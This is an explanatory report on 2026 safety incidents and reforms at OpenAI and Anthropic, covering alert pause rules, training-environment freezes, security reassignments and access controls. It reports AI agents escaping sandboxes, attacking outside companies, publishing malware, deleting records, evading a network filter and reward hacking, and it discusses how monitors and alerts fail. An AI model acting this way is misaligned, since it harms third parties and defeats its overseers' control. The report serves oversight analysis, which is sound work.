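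The safety teams were also changing during these months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites an August WIRED report of a messy reorganisation of the teams responsible for alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also left by mid-August. A reorganisation can leave it unclear who should receive a warning. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and OpenAI's report doesn't discuss it.

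### Resistance, unclear ownership or something new

In OpenAI's account, the on-call responders investigated the alert, identified its source and gave their advice. There seems to have been no rule that told them to stop the run, and nothing in the account shows them refusing a practice they could have followed. The executives in the Times' account come closer to resistance, because they put the release schedule first after employees told them about a specific gap in monitoring.

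There is good evidence that responsibilities were unclear. Knowledge from May and June did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. OpenAI also proposes to specify which teams must join a response and clarify who can make the important decisions, which suggests that staff did not already know. But the company is the main source for this explanation and has a reason to prefer it. Admitting to an unclear process is less damaging for a company than admitting that executives were told of a danger and decided not to slow down.

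OpenAI also failed to recognise what its models could do. *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, in The Next Web, quotes the company's president as writing that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The call to Hugging Face on 17 July is consistent with this, since a company that suspected its own agents would have asked different questions. Employees told The Information that the episode had shocked and unsettled the firm. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems without their knowledge, so OpenAI was not alone in failing to anticipate the behaviour. But the other companies may have been under similar pressure to move fast, so this doesn't rule out pressure as a cause.

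The breach's novelty only partly explains why OpenAI missed the warnings. Staff had already seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, though not using these abilities to attack another company. Each group had part of the evidence, and nobody had the job of putting it together.

Most likely, unclear ownership and failure to recognise the danger led to the decisions in June and July, and the executives' preference for speed helps explain the missing monitoring. Internal messages could change this view. If they showed that the on-call staff asked for a halt on 27 June and a manager refused, the case would look much more like resistance. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, so some of those records may eventually become public.

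### New defaults and decision rights

OpenAI's August reforms change what happens if nobody makes a decision. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody stopped it. Under the new rule, a severe alert pages security and research staff at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so anyone who wants to continue now has to provide the evidence.

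OpenAI has a separate target for the step before an investigation, which is to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. If both steps took their full time, about an hour would pass between the flag and the pause.

Other reforms concern decision rights, which settle who may stop, approve or restart an activity. Many of these reforms were still plans when OpenAI announced them. The table's middle column is partly inferred from what staff did in June and July.

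| Situation | Before the breach | Change announced in August 2026 | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot tell whether a severe alert is real | The run could continue | Responders are expected to pause it after 30 minutes | In use, according to OpenAI |
| Nobody answers the page | The run continued | Software ends the evaluation | In development |
| Staff see unusual behaviour by a model | They judged for themselves how serious it was | Severity levels determine who must hear of it and what they must do | In development |
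| An incident needs several kinds of expertise | It was unclear which teams had to take part | The response plan names the teams | Planned |
| Someone has to stop or restart a run | It was unclear who decided | The response plan settles who may do each | Planned |

The new default should help most with decisions like the one on 27 June. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, and that stopping a real breach saves $50 million. Pausing is then worth the cost if more than one alert in 500 is real. A responder who thinks an alert has a 1% chance of being real should therefore pause, even though 99 in 100 such pauses will be unnecessary. Under the new rule, the company has already accepted that cost and expects responders to pause, so they no longer have to justify each unnecessary pause to annoyed researchers.

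Responders can still defeat the rule by calling an alert a false positive too quickly. On 27 June they had an explanation for the alert and, under the same pressure, might have treated it as proof that the alert was false. The rule therefore depends on what counts as proof. Tracing suspicious activity to an evaluation shouldn't be enough, because the breach also came from an evaluation.

Severity levels may raise a similar problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the breach might have shown a model crossing one of them. That threshold involves a model finding previously unknown weaknesses "of all severity levels", and one expert said it was unclear whether the weaknesses in this case qualified. When a threshold is open to dispute, people can keep working while they argue about whether they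 have reached it. A threshold based on an observable event, such as any unapproved connection to the internet, would leave less room for argument but would probably produce more false alarms.

The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI requires it when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For models in the more capable Astra class, OpenAI also requires it whenever they use tools in other work. Researchers cannot opt out in these cases, so they don't have to choose between monitoring and their own deadlines, as the executives reportedly did before the breach.

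### OpenAI's claim about earlier detection

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this.

The claim is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI also reports that, during its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the behaviour seen in the incident. If the claim is based on that improved monitor, then the monitor was tested on the same incident used to improve it. A harder test would run it on a different incident and count the harmless runs it flags as well as the dangerous ones it catches.

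An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The June responders received an alert two weeks before the breach, but the run continued. The claimed benefit therefore depends on the pause rule as well as the monitor.

The 30-minute pause rule might have prevented the theft of secrets on 19 July. By OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored. Under the rule, a pause would have been due at about 12:33 if staff had received the alert at once, or at 13:03 if notification had also taken 30 minutes. Both times are before the theft, but responders would still have had to find the right run in time, and the stop would have had to work. OpenAI also describes the rule as applying to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and the July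 alert came from a security tool.

### The August pause and the Preparedness team

OpenAI's leaders also stopped some work themselves. On 25 July they ended all training and use of the research model behind the breach. In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It moved some staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September, that run restarted on 28 August.

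The pause shows that OpenAI could accept a delay after a public breach. OpenAI says the work came at "significant cost", although it gives no figure. But leaders' decision to halt training for two weeks is little evidence that an engineer on call could halt a run on an ordinary night. The pause is also hard to check. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn said that outsiders always find it difficult to tell whether a company is sincere about pausing.

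In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had similarly reported that senior staff in existing teams were taking over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two sides seem to agree on much of the new structure but disagree about whether it is still a team.

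Under this structure, specialists who sit closer to the people running the tests may hear of strange behaviour sooner. But they may also notice only the risks in their own field, and the July breach involved security, training and the behaviour of agents together. Jain's position gives the specialists a common manager, but OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether she or any of them can stop a run.

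### Whether staff follow the new rules

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI stopped the run. DT Next reported that the company's review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

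The network filter's failure doesn't prove that staff broke the pause rule, and OpenAI did stop the run. The undetected cases are more troubling for the new system, because responders can't apply a 30-minute rule if they get no alert. Some of these cases may date from before the August reforms, and if so, they aren't evidence of how the reforms are working.

After OpenAI researchers raised security concerns, the company decided later that month to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, DT Next reported. Unlike the emails before the breach, these warnings affected a release, though outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision.

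David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left the company and called its safety culture broken in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, and he cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. If that is right, giving a responder the authority to pause a run is not enough, because the stop control also has to work. Robinson knew OpenAI well after more than three years there, but an essay about its culture cannot show how often staff follow a particular rule.

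Records of each page could show that. They would include when the alert reached someone, what that person decided, how long the decision took and whether the activity stopped. It would be especially useful to know how many severe alerts responders dismissed as false positives, and how many of those dismissals proved wrong. An outsider would have to check the records, because responders who know their managers count unnecessary pauses have a reason to dismiss more alerts.

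The rules also depend on employees reporting what the monitors miss, as the team was in a position to do in May. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. The three allege that the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It answered their public letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

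Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. The three say the firings have had a chilling effect on former colleagues, which could be true even if OpenAI's reason was sound. An employee deciding whether to report an agent's odd behavior may know about the firings but not the evidence behind them. OpenAI could reduce employees' doubt about reporting by stating exactly which disclosures it forbids and which safety reports it protects.

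## Anthropic's freeze on training environments and its move of engineers to security

In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped all changes to the tasks it trains them on. That month it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The fullest account of both decisions is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 31 August, after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

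### Why flawed training environments matter

Reinforcement learning takes place in training environments, which are tasks with an automatic score. If cheating earns a good score, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might be given a program to repair and scored on the share of the program's tests that pass. If it can edit the tests, it may learn to delete the ones that fail.

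The larger worry is that the model will cheat on other tasks too. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. It had apparently learned this from other tasks that did. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model had learned these habits and lost three days of training.

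Anthropic later tested the worry by training a model on 80 of its real environments that were known to be hackable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated hacking tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack. Afterwards, it still behaved well in tests with no obvious grader, so ordinary safety evaluations would have had trouble detecting the change.

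All 80 environments in the experiment were hackable, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of those it was using in production, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary training run. Training a second model on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would test more directly whether repairs help.

Other researchers have found that cheating spreads less widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post on LessWrong, reports that cheating carried over only to a limited extent, to tasks similar to those in training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, found that learned exploits transfer in "structured but limited ways". Models that learned them sometimes did as well as before, or better, on standard measures of performance, so a team that watches only those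 measures may see nothing wrong. There is a good case for checking environments to stop a model cheating on similar tasks, but it is less certain that the checks prevent attacks on real companies.

### More warnings than reviewers could handle

Anthropic began building tools to detect reward hacking after it discovered, only late in training, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat. By spring 2026, automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person still had to judge each flagged environment. Staff produced environments faster than the system could vet them, and flaws appeared faster than anyone could filter or fix them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations and found other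 faults in code that had become messy.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company doesn't say how often or why this happened. The reviewers may have been careless, but careful reviewers can also learn to dismiss warnings, as an example with invented figures shows.

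Suppose a company has 10,000 training environments, of which 1,000 are flawed. If its monitor catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it produces 900 correct warnings and 900 false ones. At half an hour per review, reviewers would spend 900 hours checking these warnings, half of them on environments with no flaw.

The reviewer also hears more about false warnings they uphold than about correct ones they dismiss. The environment's owner will probably complain about a false warning the same day, whereas dismissing a correct one may let the model learn a bad behavior that nobody notices for months or traces back to that environment. After a few hundred harmless cases, it is natural to conclude that a warning is probably another false positive, which is true half the time.

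If reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of the correct warnings, 180 flawed environments stay in training along with the 100 that the monitor missed, for a total of 280. Improving the monitor to catch 95% of flaws instead of 90% would still leave 240 if reviewers kept dismissing a fifth of the correct warnings. Ending the wrongful dismissals without changing the monitor would leave only 100.

Warnings are harder to dismiss when precision is higher, meaning that a larger share of them are correct. The table shows the effect of the monitor wrongly flagging 1% of sound environments instead of 10%, and the effect of staff having already repaired most of the flaws. In every case, the monitor catches 90% of the flawed environments.

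| Flawed environments out of 10,000 | Sound environments wrongly flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

With the more precise monitor, a reviewer who dismisses a warning without looking will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. But precision falls as the environments improve. After a successful clean-up, 11 out of 12 warnings from the original monitor would be false, as would about half of those from the more precise one. A company that has repaired its environments therefore needs a more precise monitor than before, or its reviewers will soon go back to dismissing warnings.

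Filtering out false warnings can also remove correct ones. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the company's August assessment of its own risks, describes this trade-off in a different system that monitors how staff use AI agents inside Anthropic. A second round of filtering cut false positives by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read around 50 cases a week by hand. In two of the categories tested, the filtering also removed most of the true positives. In the invented example, a filter like that might leave about 5 false warnings and fewer than 450 correct ones. Reviewers would trust nearly every warning they saw, but more than half of the flawed environments would stay in training.

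Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with environment owners to make the monitors more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter criteria can make each false warning take longer to dismiss. If justifying each dismissal took reviewers another 20 minutes, 900 false warnings would add 300 hours of work, while 90 would add 30. The 300 hours would use up the effort reviewers are willing to put into compliance and give them a reason to resent the rule, as engineers often resent noisy code checks.

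### The April freeze

For roughly a month, nobody could change a production training environment. Anthropic doesn't report that it also stopped training or delayed a model. The freeze probably helped because someone who stops building new environments to repair old ones ordinarily falls behind colleagues who keep building. During a freeze, nobody can add anything, so an owner who makes repairs falls behind much less.

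Anthropic's environment quality and monitoring teams used the month to rebuild the underlying software. Rewards and environments must now meet an agreed specification, and the new software includes safeguards against accidental training on the chain of thought. A written specification lets owners check their work before they submit it and gives reviewers a standard to cite when an owner thinks they are being fussy.

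Meanwhile, the company asked owners to test and fix the environments they had built, since they know what each task was supposed to reward. This also makes people spend their own time repairing environments they designed badly, when they might otherwise leave the repairs to a central team. But an owner who wants to return to new work has a reason to declare an old environment fixed.

Re-certification limits that temptation. Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required every fixed environment to pass it before entering another training run. Like OpenAI's later rule on pausing after severe alerts, this changes the default. An uncertified environment stays out of training, so its owner has to get it approved. Before the freeze, a flawed environment could apparently stay in until a reviewer upheld a warning against it.

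This arrangement still depends on the reviewers. At the end of a month-long freeze, many owners may want approval at once, and a reviewer facing a long queue has a reason to approve quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how long re-certification took or how many environments failed it.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored them only after they were fixed. The figure suggests that a large share of the environments needed work, but it doesn't measure how much the freeze improved them. To measure that, Anthropic would have to repeat the search with the same methods some months later and publish both results. It has acknowledged that some flawed environments still get past its checks.

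The company also has not said whether owners objected. Senior managers can get everyone to stop by ordering a freeze without persuading anyone that it was worthwhile. If the owners were unconvinced, they might go back to building quickly once the freeze ended, and the flaws would accumulate again.

### Moving people to security

The security drive also began in early April. Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that could take priority over other work, including research. The company said its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and staff were using far more autonomous agents than existing controls could handle.

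The 150 or so product engineers were the largest group to move. Some researchers also rotated out of reinforcement learning and pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Anthropic doesn't say how long each person stayed, but if all 150 engineers had worked on the drive for ten weeks, that would come to roughly 30 years of one engineer's time.

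Reassignment avoids the main problem that the compliance budget describes. A product engineer asked to tighten access controls while facing a feature deadline has to take the time from the feature. After a move to security, that work is the engineer's job. The pause on features also helps, because colleagues who stay on product teams do not get ahead of those who moved, and managers have less reason to ask for their engineers back early.

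Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work. Exit criteria give people who want to get back to their own projects a reason to finish the security work, whereas a fixed end date would let them do very little and wait. The criteria also encourage teams to do the minimum needed to pass, so much depends on who decides whether a team has met them. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said who made that decision. It says only that most teams had met theirs by early summer.

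Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or customer data. It also says that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, that internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating, and that it has retired old infrastructure and increased monitoring of its machines. Most of these changes are built into the systems, so they don't depend on employees remembering a rule. They are likely to outlast the drive, although someone will still have to maintain them after the product engineers return to their usual work.

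### Public goals as a way to coordinate departments

A company can't reassign 150 people for every safety project that involves several departments. Anthropic also uses its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Many of the goals require departments with different managers to work together. Anthropic hopes that stating the goals publicly will be a "forcing function", and believes that an earlier public policy had this effect on its security and misuse protections.

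The idea is that a security manager who needs another department's help can point to a date the whole company has promised to meet. Without such a date, the request competes with that department's own deadlines, and the department's head may have no reason to put the request first. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version of the roadmap, so they can see goals or details that outsiders can't and ask about a missed date.

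By October 2026, the update log showed that Anthropic had met some goals, postponed some and dropped others. It completed one goal, to improve its internal red teaming, more than two months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological-weapons filters, and compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

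In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for a project on extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on a broader security upgrade. Because the goal was public, the company had to explain the change. The explanation is reasonable, since both projects concerned security and the broader one may have done more good. In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the postponed goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the accompanying physical security controls.

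Anthropic also retired a goal on keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave. For that goal, staff had checked a sample of training data and found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so they stopped running the check routinely. Dropping a redundant check frees time for more useful ones, provided the check was capable of finding problems. The goal also included testing Anthropic's arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, and the company conceded that it had done less of this than it intended.

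Anthropic writes the goals, can change them and judges whether it has met them, so the log is better evidence of what the company chose to work on than of how well it did the work. The log doesn't show whether departments cooperated more than they would have without a public deadline.

### Filters that nobody knew were off

Public goals and exit criteria help when staff know about a task but have other priorities. They would have done little about an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, because the company had not noticed it earlier. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the report, also notes the gap and its late discovery.

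The filters are classifiers that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where around 133 million exchanges took place. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors' checks could not have stopped someone seeking a biological weapon.

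The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no record of a suspicious request reached anyone who might have reviewed it. No one is reported to have refused to use the filters or complained that they slowed the work. Anthropic had adopted the practice in that it had built and required the filters, but they weren't running on this traffic. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

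After finding the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to search every message that people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It has nevertheless raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and says it now considers other such gaps more likely than it did before.

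A routine test could have helped staff who believed the filters were on, but more training or stronger incentives wouldn't have. Someone could send a harmless request known to trigger the filter, using every route to the model, and check that it is blocked each time. An alert for missing records might also have worked, because the platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, and a filter that logs nothing suspicious in a month of that traffic is probably broken.

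### What the security drive missed

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. It had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. An outside partner had built the evaluations. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

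Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had set its own clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and doing the same in the partner's environment would have prevented these incidents. But the security drive covered Anthropic's own systems and the freeze covered training, so neither applied to another organisation's test environment. For most evaluations, the company only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

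Those reviews did not find the incidents. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had noticed unusual activity before that date, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. He said the company's earlier reply had not answered this. If someone raised a concern and was ignored, the case would look much more like OpenAI's.

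Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards against hacking to isolate the test environment, verify its settings before every evaluation and state which systems the model may attack. It has also asked these partners to monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes beyond those limits. Partners have a good reason to agree, since Anthropic controls their access to the models. It is not yet clear who checks that they comply.

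### What outsiders can check

Almost all the evidence about the freeze and the security drive comes from Anthropic, which has already corrected some of what it said about the July incidents. It first described them as closer to operational failures. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found that incident because they were collecting records for an outside review by METR.

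The September assessment also makes it harder to credit the freeze or blame its shortcomings. In August, Anthropic suspected that its work on training environments had prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws had contributed to the ones that happened, an explanation that would fit almost any outcome. In September, it reported that it had looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

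Newer models show some sign of improvement. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured hacking test in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the improvement in their reasoning to updated training environments, but these included both repaired old environments and new ones meant to teach better behaviour, so the comparison can't show how much the April repairs contributed. The newer models may also behave differently on the real internet.

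METR's other work on Anthropic includes two pieces from late 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The second piece, published on 5 November, covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

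METR does not appear to have published that investigation by early November. The agreement, announced in September, runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended, so the lack of a report does not imply a problem. The agreement allows METR to read records from outside the period of the incidents and to speak to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could therefore ask whether anyone noticed the open internet connection before July, and whose job it was to check.

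## Access limits and outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to limit what their own employees can see while bringing in outside assessors who need to see a great deal. METR, for example, has to read Anthropic's internal records and question its staff to find out who noticed an open internet connection and when. But AI companies have good reason to let fewer people see such material, because rivals and foreign governments would like to steal it.

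### Staff who asked OpenAI for tighter controls

Some OpenAI employees asked for security controls and came to believe that management did not want them. In most disputes over security rules, the company wants the rule and the staff resent it. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in an investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, that employees had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic.

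Their main worry was how much any one person could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

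This openness came from universities, where machine-learning scientists have long discussed their work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to keep some of that openness, partly to attract researchers and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

In a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner then shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. If so, that partly supports Aschenbrenner, because every employee had access to details worth stealing.

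Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain all its code or its model weights. It has restricted access to sensitive work and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security because it is among the most targeted organisations in the world, and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

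The five sources are anonymous, and people satisfied with a company's security seldom contact reporters about it. But OpenAI's reply mostly concerns its present controls, so it does not contradict their account of earlier years. Will DePue, a former researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar criticism under his own name. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

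Neither side has published the requests. It would matter whether employees asked for a specific control and were refused, or gave a general warning and got no response. An employee can also want the company to restrict access but object to losing their own.

### What compartmentalisation protects and what it costs

Compartmentalisation means letting each employee see only what their own work requires. It limits how much a spy, a careless employee or a stolen password can expose. In July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the shared repository. The stolen accounts would have exposed less if their permissions had been narrower.

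Limits on file access cannot prevent some threats, such as someone recording a conversation. In October, the US Justice Department charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But a court filing also says that he used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Narrower permissions could have prevented that search if they had also applied to the tool.

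AI agents are another reason to limit access, because an agent working for an employee may be able to use that employee's permissions. An engineer who can read 20 projects but needs only two might never open the other 18, but an agent trying to finish its task might search all of them.

Access limits mostly hinder researchers. Two teams may spend weeks on the same problem because neither can see that the other has solved it. Debugging slows down when the fault lies in another team's code, because an engineer who could have read that code in an hour has to describe the symptoms and wait for someone else to look. People also miss ideas they would have had from reading about a colleague's failed experiment. These are expected effects. The Reuters investigation mentions delay and the value of open research for creativity, but gives no figures for either.

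Much depends on how a company grants exceptions to its access limits, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 20 equally sensitive projects, and each researcher needs access to only two. If the company enforces that limit, a stolen account exposes a tenth of what it did before. But if each researcher needs something from another project twice a month and loses two hours each time waiting for permission, the company loses 4,000 hours of research time a month.

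| Time lost per request | Hours lost per year | Equivalent in full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 48,000 | About 26 |
| 30 minutes | 12,000 | About 7 |
| 10 minutes | 4,000 | About 2 |

The protection is the same in every row, provided reviewers refuse requests made without a good reason. A company that wants staff to accept tighter limits should therefore use people and software to answer requests quickly. Otherwise employees will borrow colleagues' logins, as the corporate workers interviewed by Kirlappos and colleagues did. A researcher might also paste restricted code into a private message, which would be less secure than the open repository because nobody would have a record of it.

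Compartmentalisation also has a safety drawback. Before the Hugging Face breach, different OpenAI teams held separate pieces of the evidence, and stricter access limits could make such pieces harder to combine. Staff who investigate incidents may need wider access than the people whose systems they examine.

### Tighter limits and security sprints

Both companies had announced new protections before the summer of 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, and by spring 2025 it had built an in-house security team. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) describes building security measures into the company's infrastructure and models.

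El Cronista reported that by September 2026, AI companies were already keeping staff out of certain systems or limiting what training data they could consult. OpenAI had tried in the preceding months to narrow access further, to protect its intellectual property and confidential information and to stop a rogue employee from tampering with its systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI models also search the company's systems for excessive permissions. Such a search can find permissions that an employee was given for an old project, no longer needs, and has little reason to report.

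In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. OpenAI has confirmed the proportion but calls them product engineers, according to ANI's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Like Anthropic, which moved 150 engineers in April, OpenAI took the time from product work instead of asking people to find it themselves.

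Sottiaux recently took charge of the effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Employees had earlier told the New York Times that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey made many day-to-day security decisions. As a product executive, Sottiaux can release engineers from their product deadlines, but he also has a reason to want them back when a launch approaches.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* appears to describe the same sprint, a short period in which staff concentrate on one job. The company declared an internal "code red", brought in more than 250 people, and put the work ahead of everything except critical business operations. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Follow-up checks then found that some repairs engineers had added to the code were not running on OpenAI's machines. A team counting completed code changes would have recorded some weaknesses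 as fixed while an attacker could still use them.

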